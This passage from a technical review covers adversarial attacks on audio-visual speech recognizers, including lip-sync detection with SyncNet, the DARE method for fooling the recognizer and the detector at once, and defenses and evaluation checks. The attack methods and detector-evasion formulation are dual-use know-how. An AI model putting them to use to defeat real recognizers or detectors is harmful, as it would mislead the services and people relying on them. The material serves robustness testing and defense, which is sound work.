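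An AUC of 0.77 is worse in practice than it may look. Suppose the scores of clean and attacked clips both follow normal distributions with the same spread. The share of attacks the detector finds then depends as follows on how many clean clips the operator is willing to flag by mistake:

| AUC | Attacks found, 5% false alarms | Attacks found, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 27% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% |

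Suppose a service receives 10,000 clips, 10 of which contain an attack. At a 5% false alarm rate, its detector flags about 500 clean clips. It also catches nine or ten of the attacks if its AUC is 0.99, or two or three if its AUC is 0.77. Ma and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct, and so depends on the proportion of attacked clips in the test. With equal numbers of clean and attacked clips, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67, so a score near that value is very little evidence that a detector can tell them apart.

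Confidence scores also vary between speakers in clean clips. Niu reports a range of 5.89 to 7.64 for four speakers in the GRID dataset and 4.01 to 8.28 across speakers in the Lip2Wav dataset. An attack that lowered the highest-scoring GRID speaker's confidence by 1.5 would leave it at 6.14, still above the lowest-scoring GRID speaker's clean score. A single threshold would therefore flag some people's ordinary speech and miss attacks on others. Where the speakers are known, a separate threshold for each, set from clean recordings, should work better.

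Clip length also matters. Chung and Zisserman found the right offset, with any error too small for people to notice, 81% of the time from one 0.2-second sample and more than 99% of the time when they averaged over a clip. In the related task of identifying who is speaking in a scene, SyncNet's score for one person rose from 83.4% with 10-frame averages to 100% with 100-frame averages. An LRW clip has 29 frames, which form 25 overlapping groups of five, while a GRID clip has 75 frames and 71 groups, so SyncNet's confidence should be steadier on GRID. LRW has the advantage of coming from BBC television, as SyncNet's training data did. SyncNet may work less well on phone video.

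Nayak, Schuler and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Dive Into Neural Synchrony Evaluation for Audio visual Translation*, point out that SyncNet was designed to correct time shifts, but researchers now also use it to measure jitter, meaning local mismatches between sound and lips, in computer-generated mouths and synthetic speech. Detecting attacks is even further from SyncNet's training, in which every false pair matched lip video with ordinary speech from a different moment.

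Disturbances other than attacks can also lower the confidence. Chung and Zisserman note that dubbed speech doesn't correlate with the lips on screen and that moments without speech carry little information. Babble, echo or heavy compression could also move the audio and video vectors apart. The check might then raise the most false alarms in noisy sound, which is the main reason to add a camera to a recognizer. A test of the detector should include clean speech with ordinary noise added, and with random perturbations of the same size as the attack. If those lower the score just as much, the detector is measuring sound and picture quality rather than detecting attacks.

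The synchronization check at least takes little compute. Years ago, SyncNet ran much faster than real time on a mid-range laptop, not counting face detection, which a recognizer that crops the mouth has to do anyway.

### DARE: fooling the recognizer and the detector together

The detection results describe an attacker who ignores the detector. Mishra, Gupta and Gupta (2021), in *DARE*, responded with a targeted attack on the recognizer and the detection network at once. SyncNet is a neural network, so an attacker with its parameters can compute how each audio sample and pixel affects the confidence, just as for the transcript. In general terms, an attack on both networks minimizes

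recognition loss for the target + λ · max(τ − C, 0)

where C is the confidence, τ is the detector's threshold and λ sets how much avoiding detection matters. This is the general form of such an attack, not a formula quoted from DARE. With a threshold of 5, the attacked clip in the SyncNet example has a confidence of 2.7, so its penalty is 2.3λ. Once the confidence reaches 5 the penalty disappears, and the attack can spend the rest of its effort on the transcript.

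Changing the transcript is harder than passing the synchronization check, because the recognizer starts with the right transcript, while SyncNet's confidence is already high and the attack only has to keep it there. The confidence is the median distance minus the smallest, so the attacker can keep it high by keeping the vectors close at the best offset or by pushing them further apart at the others. Neither method requires lip movements that match the false sentence. A person watching with the sound off might still see "blue" even though SyncNet's confidence remains high.

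In a CV, co-author Anup Kumar Gupta reports a 100% success rate for an attack that fools both audio-visual recognizers and the detection algorithm at once. The CV dates the work to May–November 2020, after the first version of Ma and colleagues' paper and before its revision in February 2021. It also gives 100% for FATALRead, the earlier attack on lip video, and more than 99% against popular defenses. The CV lists these self-reported figures without a budget, a distortion or a detection threshold. They are evidence that the synchronization check can fail completely against an attacker who prepares for it, but we can't tell from them how visible or audible the perturbations have to be.

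That threshold matters because a detector can be set to miss fewer attacks by allowing more false alarms. A 100% attack success rate would be much less impressive if the threshold flags one clean clip in a thousand than if it flags one in ten. A replication should fix the false-alarm rate on clean clips before testing attacks, and count an attack as successful only if the same clip produces the target transcript and passes the check. Reporting the two rates separately isn't enough, because if 90% of clips fool the recognizer and 90% pass the detector, the share that does both could be anywhere from 80% to 90%.

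Running the attack with λ at zero and then above zero, at the same budgets, would show how much the detector hinders the attacker. If exact-target success hardly drops, the detector adds little protection against an attacker who knows about it. If the attacker needs twice the budget to get the same result, the check still has some value because the larger perturbation is easier to notice.

Keeping the detection network secret might help more than choosing a better threshold, because perturbations transferred poorly between the active-speaker detectors that Chen and colleagues attacked. But Nayak and colleagues note that SyncNet's code and trained weights are public, so an operator who uses them unchanged gives the attacker everything needed to compute C. Retraining the network privately would prevent this, though the attacker could still compute perturbations on several substitute networks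 and hope that they transfer.

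## How far the untouched stream restores the transcript

Suppose an attacker has taken over the sound completely. The audio half of the recognizer gives the target word t a probability of 1 and the correct word y a probability of 0, while the lip video is clean. Whether the lips can still win depends on how the recognizer combines the two halves. The easiest design to analyze takes a weighted average of the word probabilities:

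p(word) = w_a · p_a(word) + w_v · p_v(word)

Here w_a and w_v are the weights on the sound and the video, and they add up to 1. After the takeover, y scores w_v · p_v(y) and t scores w_a + w_v · p_v(t), so the correct word beats the target only if

w_v · (p_v(y) − p_v(t)) > w_a

If the lip video gives y a probability of 0.8 and t a probability of 0.05, t still scores higher with equal weights, at 0.525 against 0.40 for y. With a video weight of 0.6, y scores 0.48 and t scores 0.43. The two scores are equal at a video weight of about 0.57.

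The guarantee holds however loud the perturbation is, because the audio half contributes at most w_a. Since p_v(y) − p_v(t) can't exceed 1, protecting against an attacker who controls the sound requires a video weight above 0.5. Protecting against one who controls the video likewise requires a sound weight above 0.5, so no fixed pair of weights does both. If the video model assigns "bat" and "pat" a probability of 0.4 each, the left side of the inequality is zero and no weight protects the correct word.

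Giving the lip video more weight than the sound also lowers accuracy on clean recordings, because lip reading often gives wrong words high scores. Suppose the correct word scores 0.98 from the sound and 0.05 from the lips, while a wrong word scores 0.01 and 0.9. With equal weights, the correct word wins by 0.515 to 0.455, but with a video weight of 0.6 it loses by 0.422 to 0.544.

Many attacks will only partly control the audio stream's output, which leaves a smaller error for the lip stream to offset. With equal weights and the lip probabilities from the first example, the system still picks the correct word as long as the target word's lead over it in the audio stream is below 0.75.

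### Summed scores and learned fusion

A recognizer that adds log probabilities instead of averaging probabilities loses this protection. In the first example, the video favors the correct word over the target by ln(0.8/0.05), or 2.8. If the attack lowers the correct word's probability in the sound to one in a million and raises the target's close to 1, the sound favors the target by 13.8. The video then needs a weight of at least 0.83 to restore the correct word. If the attack lowers that probability to one in a trillion, the video needs a weight of at least 0.91. No fixed weight below 1 is safe against every attack, because a logarithm has no lower limit.

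Lowering the probability that the audio stream gives the correct word from 0.01 to 0.000001 makes almost no difference if the system averages the two streams' probabilities, but it adds 9.2 to the target word's lead if the system sums their natural logs. Only testing can show how far an attacker can shift the probabilities within a given limit on the perturbation.

Learned fusion is even harder to bound. Ma and colleagues attacked recognizers that concatenate the features of the two streams and pass them through two more recurrent layers. *Interpreting the Role of Visemes in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (Papadopoulos and Harte, 2025) studies the internal features of AV-HuBERT, whose base version has 12 Transformer layers after fusion. Such a model has no separate p_v that stays unchanged under the attack. Every layer after fusion mixes the streams, so a perturbation in the sound can change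 how the network processes clean lip video.

A tester could bound the damage by taking the largest factor by which each layer can enlarge a change and multiplying these factors across all layers. If each of 12 layers could at most double a change, the bound would be a factor of 4,096. The true effect might be a tiny fraction of that, so the bound could be correct but too loose to be useful.

Even the simple average gives less protection when a sequence decoder transcribes whole sentences. If the attack changes the second word, the decoder uses that wrong word as context when it weighs the lip evidence for the third. The inequality therefore protects a word only if the words before it are correct.

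### One stream attacked, or both

The only direct results on speech transcription come from attacks on both streams. There appears to be no published word error rate (WER) for attacks on only the sound or only the lip video of a fused speech recognizer.

Clean error rates at least provide a benchmark for a recognizer that switches off the attacked stream and transcribes from the other one. Under an attack on the sound, its WER would be its ordinary lip-reading WER, which Lin, Petridis and colleagues measured for AV-HuBERT at 34.1% on LRS3 and 65.1% on their matched YouTube set. If the attack has raised the sound-only WER to 100%, recovery would be 67% on LRS3 and 46% on the matched set. For USR, which also accepts either stream alone, the same calculation gives 79% and 54%. Under an attack on the lips, AV-HuBERT would have a sound-only WER of 2.0% on LRS3, a recovery of more than 99%.

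A fused recognizer might beat this benchmark, because a person can still understand the attacked sound and the recognizer might get something from it too. But if the fused recognizer does worse than the benchmark, the attacked stream is hurting it more than losing that stream would.

The table sets these figures beside the nearest experiment that attacked each stream separately, the study of active speaker detection by Chen and colleagues.

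| Attacked stream | Measured on fused speech recognizers | AV-HuBERT on LRS3, using only the clean stream | Speaker detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.20% of LRW words correct | 1.5% WER with both streams | 100% |
| Sound | no published result found | 34.1% WER | 99% |
| Lip video | no published result found | 2.0% WER | 77% |
| Both | at most 0.07% of LRW words correct under BIM; exact GRID target in up to 77% of attempts | no clean stream left | 65.2% |

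The last two columns show opposite patterns. Lip-reading error rates suggest that attacking the sound should damage transcription more than attacking the video, but the speaker detector performed worse when the video was attacked.

The joint attacks on speech hint at which is right. In Ma and colleagues' one-step attack on LRW, quadrupling the audio budget from 256 to 1,024, with the video budget at 4, lowered accuracy from 38.27% to 15.20%. Quadrupling the video budget from 4 to 16, with the audio budget at 256, lowered accuracy from 38.27% to only 32.80%. Both used one step, so the number of steps can't explain the difference.

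GRID shows the same pattern. With budgets of 512 for the sound and 4 for the video, the attack produced the exact target sentence 19% of the time. Doubling the audio budget raised that to 66%, while doubling the video budget instead raised it to 36%. In these recognizers, increasing the audio budget helped the attacker more than increasing the video budget by the same proportion, but Ma and colleagues found that it also made the changes to the sound easier to notice.

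Clean lip video could still help substantially. The budgets never reach zero, and the first few grey levels of perturbation may do most of the damage. With the audio budget at 256, reducing the video budget from 16 to 8 raised LRW accuracy by 1.9 points, and reducing it from 8 to 4 raised it by another 3.5. The gains get larger as the video gets cleaner, but we can't tell from these numbers how much removing the remaining perturbation would add.

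### Why the speaker detector had more trouble with video

Chen and colleagues chose 450 clips that their speaker detector, TalkNet, already classified correctly, so the score starts at 100%. On the full evaluation set, TalkNet scored 92.58% on clean inputs.

The two clean streams helped more than the single-stream results suggest. Attacking the sound alone lowered the detector's score by 1 point and attacking the video alone lowered it by 23, but attacking both lowered it by 34.8. Clean sound therefore saved 11.8 points when the video was under attack. A tester who saw only the 99% score from the sound attack might have concluded that the detector hardly used the sound.

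Chen and colleagues suggest that video attacks worked better because a clip has far fewer audio samples than pixels. The limits on how much the attack could change each stream may matter at least as much. If the sound runs from −1 to 1, their audio limit of 0.0005 is about 16 steps of a 16-bit sample, a sixteenth of the smallest audio limit that Ma and colleagues used. Under the joint attack, TalkNet's internal video features changed by 32% of their original size on average, and its audio features by 17%. These features already contain some information from the other stream, but the difference is consistent with a stronger attack on the video.

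Chen and colleagues tested whether people could spot the changes. Five volunteers judged 12 pairs of clips and were right 53.33% of the time, close to guessing. They judged the sound and video changes together, so the test doesn't show that the two were equally hard to notice.

Even with matched budgets, the result would be hard to apply to transcription. A soundtrack can show that somebody is talking, but the detector needs the face to determine whether a particular person is the one talking. In transcription, the sound carries most of the evidence about the words, so attacking the sound could easily do more damage than attacking the video. This seems to be the case in question answering, where attacking only the sound reduced a model's accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9% in *SoundBreak*.

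### When the sound and the lips say different words

Other experiments use real speech without any perturbation. In the McGurk effect, a person hears "ba", sees lips saying "ga" and often reports "da", a syllable that neither stream contains. Researchers have given neural networks similarly mismatched sound and video, partly to see which stream has more influence on the output.

In *Artificial Neural Networks Trained on Noisy Speech Exhibit the McGurk Effect*, Grasse and Tata (2024) tested AV-HuBERT, an older recognizer called Deep AVSR, and a small network of their own that learns without transcripts. They used nine sets of three words. In one set, the sound of "bat" is paired with the lips of "vet", and the two may blend into "vat". For each conflicting clip, they checked which of the three words had internal features most similar to the clip's.

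All the networks output the lip word or the blended word more often if their training had included noisy sound, probably because noise makes the lips more useful for recognizing words. Training on noisy sound might therefore make a recognizer more robust to attacks on the sound but less robust to attacks on the lip video. Nobody seems to have tested that trade-off with adversarial examples.

Grasse and Tata trained their own network at several noise levels. Its use of the lips increased with the noise until the noise was 5 dB louder than the speech. At 10 and 15 dB louder, the network followed the sound every time the two conflicted, even though it still classified at least 95% of matching clips correctly. The researchers don't know why. A tester therefore can't infer from noisy training, or from good accuracy on matching streams, that the lips will affect the output when the streams conflict.

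*Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise* (Portillo López, 2026) tested AV-HuBERT on 25 clips that paired the sound "ba" with lips saying "ga". The model classified 17 clips as "da", eight as "ba" and none as "ga". When the lips matched the sound, it classified 24 of 25 clips as "ba". Of 44 people who each judged one conflicting clip, 21 reported "da".

The paper describes the model's 68% as significantly above the human 48%, but with so few trials a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Portillo López also used AV-HuBERT without training it further for the task. Pretraining teaches the model to predict labels for clusters of sounds, not syllables such as "ba", so the reported syllable probabilities are hard to interpret. I think this is weak evidence that conflicting lip movements can change AV-HuBERT's output, and it doesn't show how often they do so in a full transcript.

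Schweitzer, Montagnini and colleagues compared AV-HuBERT with people in *Multimodal Integration in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, using methods from psychophysics, the experimental study of perception. Their preliminary results suggest that the model integrates sound and lip movements only moderately well by human standards.

Blended words matter for measuring recovery. If an attacker pushes the sound towards "ga" while the clean lips say "ba", the recognizer may write "da". The lips have then stopped the targeted attack without restoring the transcript. A test should count correct words, target words and other words separately, because the attacker's success rate can fall without the WER improving. Confidence scores may not reveal these errors either. In Portillo López's experiment, the model was about as confident in its blended answers as in its answers to matching clips.

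These conflict experiments set neither an upper nor a lower limit on the effect of an adversarial perturbation. The lips of "ga" are natural speech, chosen without reference to the network. A perturbation follows the network's gradient and can push its features beyond anything in natural speech, so lips that determine the transcript in a natural conflict may not do so under an attack. On the other hand, replacing the whole video can change individual pixels by far more than a budget of four grey levels allows.

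Swapping the sound between clips is still a quick first check. A tester can take two GRID clips by the same speaker whose commands differ only in the color, align them, and play the sound of one over the lips of the other. If the recognizer always transcribes the color in the sound, its lip input is unlikely to stop an attack that makes the sound resemble another color to the audio encoder. If it transcribes the color from the lips, the adversarial attack itself is still worth running.

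### A low error rate doesn't mean good use of the lips

The recognizer that performs best in ordinary noise may not be the one that benefits most from lip video. In *Uncovering the Visual Contribution in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, Lin and Harte (2024) measured how much more noise each of three recognizers could tolerate with video than without it. They took the WER of the sound-only version when the noise was as loud as the speech, then found the noise level at which the fused version had the same WER. The difference between the two noise levels, in decibels, is the effective SNR gain.

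They also painted over the lips for a third of the frames in each word and measured WER with noise as loud as the speech. The table gives the results. All the error rates are from LRS2, a collection of BBC television clips.

| Recognizer | Gain on LRS2 | Gain on LRS3 | WER, lips visible | WER, first third hidden | WER, middle third hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-AVSR | 3.7 dB | 2.5 dB | 3.5% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
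| AVEC | 6.1 dB | 4.4 dB | 15.6% | 24.6% | 27.0% |
| AV-RelScore | 4.0 dB | 2.3 dB | 13.0% | 21.5% | 21.5% |

Auto-AVSR made by far the fewest errors, probably because it had the most training data, but its gain was the smallest on LRS2 and nearly the smallest on LRS3. AVEC did worst in noise and had the largest gain on both datasets. Lin and Harte suggest that AVEC's extra training losses before fusion may have forced it to learn more from the video.

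As a rough estimate, the gains suggest that clean lips would be a modest obstacle to an attack on the sound if the perturbation behaved like ordinary noise. Auto-AVSR's gain of 2.5 dB on LRS3 corresponds to noise with 1.33 times the amplitude, so an attacker could cancel it by raising the audio budget by a third. AVEC's gain of 6.1 dB on LRS2 corresponds to about twice the amplitude, so the attacker would have to double the budget, which is one step on the scale of 256, 512 and 1,024 that Ma and colleagues used.

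Perturbations don't behave like ordinary noise, so the estimate could be wrong in either direction. Clean lip video could help less than estimated, because an attack can use the fusion layers to weaken its influence. It could also help more, because the original speech is largely intact under the perturbation and the lips might help a recognizer pick it out. The estimate is a guess to check against a real attack. A tester who finds that clean video helps much more than estimated should first suspect that the attack on the fused model was too weak.

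A small gain doesn't mean that a recognizer ignores the lips. Hiding a third of the lip frames raised Auto-AVSR's errors by about 70%. AV-RelScore's errors rose by 65%, even though its training included covered lips and it has a module that weighs each stream by its reliability. If the module can't fully make up for missing lips, there is little reason to expect it to handle lips that an attacker has optimized.

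Lin and Harte also checked whether the recognizers made fewer errors on words that are easier to lip-read, using scores for how well people can guess each word from silent video. AVEC's fused version did so in heavy noise, with a correlation of about −0.15. Auto-AVSR's fused version showed no significant relationship, although its lip-reading version did, so the fused model apparently made less use of the information in the video.

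Clean lip video can't help equally with every sound. Papadopoulos and Harte trained a small classifier on AV-HuBERT's internal features to sort English speech into 14 visemes, or mouth-shape categories. It was right 69.45% of the time when the model received only video, 84.82% with video and very noisy sound, and 93.3% with video and clean sound. So even the mouth-shape category, which the video should supply, is often unclear in the features without sound.

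Adding clean sound raised the classifier's F1 score by only 0.06 for f and v, but by 0.342 for a group that includes k, g, n and l. In the fusion inequality, p_v(y) − p_v(t) should usually be large when the attacker wants to replace an f with an s and small when the target is an n in place of a k. However, the classifier shows what the features contain, and the decoder may not use all of it.

### Why a second stream can make an attack easier

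*On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2022) proves that clean lip video doesn't always help. For at least one clip, an attack on one stream fools the fused model while staying within the budget needed to fool a model that uses that stream alone.

The proof uses a two-class model that adds a score from each stream, and a negative total means the correct answer. Suppose the clean sound scores −3, which is correct, and the clean lips score +2, which is wrong. The total is −1, so the fused model is right. An attacker has to raise the sound's score by more than 3 to fool a sound-only model, but by just over 1 to fool the fused model, because the lips already add 2 toward the wrong answer.

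If the lips instead score −2, they agree with the sound and the total is −5, so the attacker has to raise the sound's score by more than 5. The lip video therefore makes the attack harder on one clip and easier on another.

The theorem depends on a clip where the streams disagree before the attack. It shows only that such a clip can exist, not that fused models are less robust on average. In one branch of the proof, the lip stream outweighs the sound from the start, so the fused model is wrong even without an attack. The proof also covers only models that add two scores, whereas AV-HuBERT and similar recognizers keep mixing the streams after fusion.

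Which stream is weaker depends on the task and the data, so Li and colleagues' experiments on event recognition don't settle the question for speech. On one dataset, attacking only the sound lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and on another it lowered accuracy more than attacking only the video. Tian and Xu found that event classifiers with one stream attacked did worse than a model that used only the clean stream.

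In speech recognition, how well the untouched stream can restore the transcript depends partly on how often that stream is wrong without an attack. AV-HuBERT's clean error rates on LRS3 suggest that when an attacker changes the sound, the lip video may favor the wrong word for roughly a third of the words, compared with about one word in fifty for the sound when the attacker changes the lip video. These figures are rough because word error rate (WER) also counts inserted words, and a wrong lip-reading transcript may still contain some evidence for the right word.

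A tester can check this by transcribing each clip from the clean stream alone and marking which words are right and which are wrong. If the attack on the fused recognizer mostly changes the words marked wrong, the clean stream is protecting the words it can identify, and better lip reading should help. If the attack changes right and wrong words equally often, the problem is more likely to be in the fusion.

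## Making a recognizer harder to fool, and checking that it is

Developers can defend a recognizer by filtering its input, or by changing how it learns and how it combines sound and lip video. Researchers have tested these defenses mostly against noise and missing video. There is very little evidence of how well they work against attacks on audio-visual speech recognizers.

### Filtering the input

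Compressing, smoothing or resampling the input removes fine detail and may remove the adversarial perturbation with it. Ma and colleagues list such input transformations among the known kinds of defense and note that, unlike the others, they don't require retraining the model.

A smoothing filter that replaces each audio sample with the average of itself and its two neighbors shrinks a perturbation alternating between +256 and −256 to about ±85, but leaves a run of +256 unchanged. Resampling from 16,000 to 8,000 samples per second and back removes everything above 4 kHz. Most of Roh and colleagues' compression-resistant perturbation was below that frequency and would survive.

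Filtering the audio also removes some of the speech. Much of the difference between "s" and "f" is above 4 kHz, though a fused recognizer might still tell them apart by the lips, which look different for the two sounds. Smoothing the video is riskier because it can hide brief lip closures. If a speaker closes their lips for two frames and the filter averages three, no frame shows a fully closed mouth, which makes "p", "b" and "m" harder to see.

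An attacker who knows about the filter can include it in the optimization. Smoothing and resampling are weighted sums, so the attacker can compute gradients through them directly, and can handle compression with the workaround used for MP3. If the filter's strength varies at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random settings, as audio attacks do with simulated rooms.

Tests of filtering on speech have so far covered sound and lip video separately. MP3 compression barely lowered the word error rate under Armory's attack on a sound-only recognizer, and FATALRead reportedly got past transformation defenses in lip reading. There appears to be no published test on a recognizer that combines the two, but filtering is easy enough to try first.

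### Training with one stream removed

Modality dropout blanks one stream in some of the training clips, so the recognizer learns to transcribe from either stream alone. The table shows its effect on the clean-speech word error rates of u-HuBERT, a relative of AV-HuBERT that accepts sound, lip video or both.

| Dropout during fine-tuning | Both streams | Sound only | Video only |
|---|---|---|---|
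| None | 1.48% | 2.43% | 34.37% |
| Both dropout settings at 0.5 | 1.57% | 2.00% | 29.73% |
| Range over nine combinations of settings | 1.43–1.71% | 1.82–2.22% | 28.85–30.88% |

All nine combinations improved transcription from one stream alone, but only two improved it from both together. Most of the differences with both streams are small enough that they could be chance, since repeated training runs of a similar model had a standard deviation of 0.08 points. The gain of 3.5 to 5.5 points on video is much too large to be chance.

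Every model in the table, including the one in the first row, was pretrained with dropout, so the table understates dropout's effect. In another experiment, u-HuBERT was fine-tuned on lip video alone and then tested on transcribing sound. Its WER was 2.88% with dropout in pretraining and 32.80% without it.

Dropout's main benefit against attacks is a better fallback. An operator who knows that the sound is compromised can switch it off and get a WER of about 30% instead of 34%. Dropout doesn't detect the compromised sound, so the operator needs another way to know when to switch it off.

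In *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Mandarin recognizers with dropout on only the video, at rates from 0 to 0.7. Higher rates reduced errors when most of the video was missing but increased them when none was. They also made the transcripts and internal features more like those of a sound-only recognizer. Such a recognizer may be harder to attack through lip video, but clean lip video will also do less to correct attacked sound.

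To limit this drift, Dai and colleagues train a teacher model on complete clips, then train a copy on clips with missing frames while keeping its internal features close to the teacher's. The method requires a second round of training, and they developed it for missing frames and noisy, overlapping speech, not for attacks.

### Google's test for missing video

*On Robustness to Missing Video for Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (Chang, Braga and colleagues, 2023) proposes two conditions for robustness. First, a recognizer trained on sound and video must never do worse than the same design trained on sound alone, however much video is missing. Second, giving it more video must never increase its errors. Differences within the 95% confidence interval don't count as violations.

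The Google researchers test six patterns of missing video. A clip can lose all its video, frames at random, frames at a fixed rate, or a continuous stretch at the start, middle or end. Losing every second frame does much less harm than losing half the clip in one piece.

The table gives word error rates for one design, which concatenates the features of the two streams, with babble as loud as the speech.

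| Training method | All video present | Every second frame missing | No video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 33.54% | 33.54% | 33.54% |
| Both streams, no dropout | 24.96% | 25.90% | 35.51% |
| Whole video dropped at random | 24.33% | 26.66% | 31.67% |
| Single frames dropped at random | 27.58% | 27.56% | 32.54% |
| Cascade | 26.12% | 28.73% | 31.08% |

Without dropout, the recognizer fails the first condition because it does worse with no video than the sound-only model. With single-frame dropout, it fails the second because its word error rate (WER) fell from 27.58% to 26.51% when an eighth of the frames were missing.

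The cascade places an audio-visual model on top of a sound-only one and uses the upper model only for frames that have video. It was the only method that passed in every setting Chang and colleagues tried. But with complete video in this noise, it made more errors than a recognizer trained by dropping whole videos.

A clean stream doesn't guarantee a usable transcript, even when nobody has optimized the other stream to cause errors. On speech without added noise, a design that combines the streams through attention had a WER of 19.15% with video and 98.33% when the video was missing. The sound-only version scored 17.34%. Dropping whole videos during training reduced the 98.33% to 20.14%, and the cascade reduced it to 17.37%.

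Newer designs can pass the test with dropout alone. *Conformers are All You Need for Visual Speech Recognition* (2023) reports that a recognizer trained with the video removed from half the clips passed five of these patterns on LRS3 with moderate noise.

### Why a misleading stream is harder

During training, a network can learn to recognize a missing stream, which it usually receives as zeros, but an attacked stream looks like ordinary speech and contains evidence for the wrong words.

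Suppose a recognizer adds an audio score and a video score for each word, and the correct word leads by 3 points on audio. If the video is missing, it adds nothing and the correct word still wins. If an attacker alters the video so that another word leads by 5 points on video, the correct word loses by 2. Training with blank video helps the recognizer work from audio alone, but doesn't train it to discount a high video score for the wrong word.

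The cascade has the same gap because it relies on a face tracker to identify missing frames. An attacked frame still contains a face, so it goes to the audio-visual model. The cascade should help against an attacker who only disables face detection, since frames where detection fails take the sound-only path.

Good performance in noise can be just as misleading. On noisy speech, clean lip video lowered u-HuBERT's WER from 20.25% to 4.36%, compared with 1.34% on clean speech. The recovery formula gives 84%, but that figure applies only to noise that was not optimized to fool the recognizer.

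A tester can still apply Google's first condition to an attack on the lip video by checking that the fused recognizer does no worse than a sound-only model on the same clean sound.

### Weighting each stream by reliability

Reliability weighting reduces the influence of an audio or video stream that seems damaged. For example, Lim and colleagues' router gives the video more weight when the sound and lips don't match.

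In noise, it lowered the average WER on LRS3 from 13.43% to 7.70% for a recognizer fine-tuned on clean speech. The benefit was smaller for a recognizer already trained on noisy speech, with the average falling from 8.60% to 7.18% on LRS3 and from 19.00% to 18.40% on LRS2. In the loudest babble on LRS2, WER rose from 24.09% to 25.00%.

In a smaller experiment, nearly half of the gain came from making the network larger. The baseline had an average WER of 7.77%. Adding ordinary self-attention layers without the router lowered it to 7.24%, and the full method lowered it to 6.67%. The router also needs its own pretrained sound and video encoders, which add computation every time the recognizer runs.

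The main weakness against an attack is still that a mismatch between sound and video doesn't show which one is wrong. Suppose a clean clip has a similarity score of 0.8, which gives the video a weight of tanh(1 − 0.8), or 0.20. If an attack on the lip video lowers the score to 0.2, the weight rises to tanh(1 − 0.2), or 0.66, so the attacked video gets more than three times the weight it had when clean.

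Lim and colleagues tested the router only in noise, not under attack. A safer design would judge the quality of each stream separately, but an attacker could also target the networks that make those estimates. A fair test has to compute gradients through both the router and the recognizer.

### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training attacks the model repeatedly during training and teaches it to give the correct answer anyway:

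minimize over θ: max over δ_A, δ_V of loss(sound + δ_A, video + δ_V; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and δ_A and δ_V are the perturbations to the sound and video, each within its budget. The inner attack slows training. If it takes ten steps, each update needs about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one, so a week of training becomes roughly eleven weeks.

Zhang and colleagues reduce this computation by dividing each clip into short segments, computing one perturbation from a sample of frames in each segment and applying it to the whole segment. They also vary the difficulty in cycles, raising the share of frames sampled, the share of neurons switched off in the fusion layer and the number of attack steps together, then lowering them again. Sampling more frames makes the model more robust but slows training, and the added benefit is small at high sampling rates.

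The new method was tested on eight models that recognize events in video. The methods based on adversarial training beat the others by 10.9%, and the new method beat the next best by 2.28% on average. That lead may come partly from the test, which used the same combination of attacks that the new method had trained on. The paper warns that adversarial training can overfit to particular attacks.

Sharing one perturbation across a segment may also work less well for lip reading. Motion filters can cancel a static perturbation, so a model could train on many such examples and still be vulnerable to flicker. Training for lip reading should therefore include some perturbations that change in every frame, even though they take more computation.

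Training on both streams can also make one less vulnerable but the other more so. When Chen and colleagues trained their active speaker detector on attacked examples, its score under three attacks rose by 10 to 13 points. The attacks then changed its internal video features less than before but its sound features considerably more. The same shift could be serious in speech recognition, where sound provides most of the evidence. A builder should include sound-only, video-only and joint attacks in training, then test the recognizer against each type separately.

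Neither experiment measured transcription, so the benefit for a fused speech recognizer is unknown. Accuracy on clean speech probably falls, but by an unknown amount. Chang and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that resistance to attacks requires a larger model or some loss of clean accuracy.

### Signs that an attack was too weak

The WER from an attack is a lower limit on the damage possible within its budget, because a better attack might find a more damaging perturbation. A low WER can therefore mean either that the defense works or that the attack was weak. Some defenses make it hard to tell which, because they leave the model without useful gradients, an effect Ma and colleagues call gradient masking.

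| Result | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| One large step does more damage than many small ones | Bad step size or loss | Smaller steps, a loss on raw scores |
| The WER is still rising at the last step | The attack stopped early | More steps, until the curve is flat |
| Random starting points give very different results | The attack gets stuck | More restarts, keeping the worst result for each clip |
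| A larger budget doesn't raise the WER | Blocked or tiny gradients | A check of the gradient against measured changes in the loss |
| A perturbation from another model does more damage | Misleading gradients in the defended model | Attacks through substitute models or output scores |
| A defense works only when the attacker ignores it | No adaptation to the defense | Gradients through the defense |

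A larger budget can't make the best possible attack weaker, because every perturbation allowed at ε = 4 is also allowed at ε = 8. Errors that fall as the budget grows therefore indicate a flaw in the attack, unlike in Google's test, where errors that fall as more video goes missing indicate a flaw in the recognizer.

Restarts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. If an attack succeeds from 30% of the starting points on a particular clip, one attempt will probably fail, but at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 97% of the time. Keeping the worst of ten results also raises the WER measured under random noise, so the noise baseline needs to be the worst of ten draws too.

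To find a blocked gradient, the tester can add a tiny random change to the input and compare the measured change in the loss with the change the gradient predicts. A predicted rise of 0.010 and a measured rise of 0.011 are close enough. If the gradient predicts zero but the loss changes, some step in the preprocessing isn't passing the gradient back. The tester then has to replace that step with a differentiable version or approximate its gradient.

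Another useful check is to raise the attack's budget to its maximum. An attacker who can change every audio sample and pixel without limit can replace the clip with a recording of another sentence, so accuracy should fall to zero. If the attacker can change only one stream, the recognizer may still get many words right from the other, so the tester should instead compare the attack with simple replacements, such as a black screen or the lips from another clip. If a replacement does more damage than the full-budget attack, the attack has failed to find an obvious change. The attention design described earlier lost nearly every word without video, so a full-budget attack on its video should do at least as much damage as blank frames.

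How the attacker adapts depends on the defense. Against a synchronization check, the attacker targets the recognizer and the synchronization network at once, as DARE does. Against adversarial training, the attacker uses attacks and perturbation budgets that the model wasn't trained on.

### A robustness claim that needs these checks

In *Multifaceted Evaluation of Audio-Visual Capability for MLLMs*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2025) conclude that language models with sound and video inputs are more robust to attack than a traditional audio-visual classifier. They attacked only the video because the models' audio preprocessing blocked gradients. The table shows accuracy at recognizing human actions in the Kinetics50 dataset.

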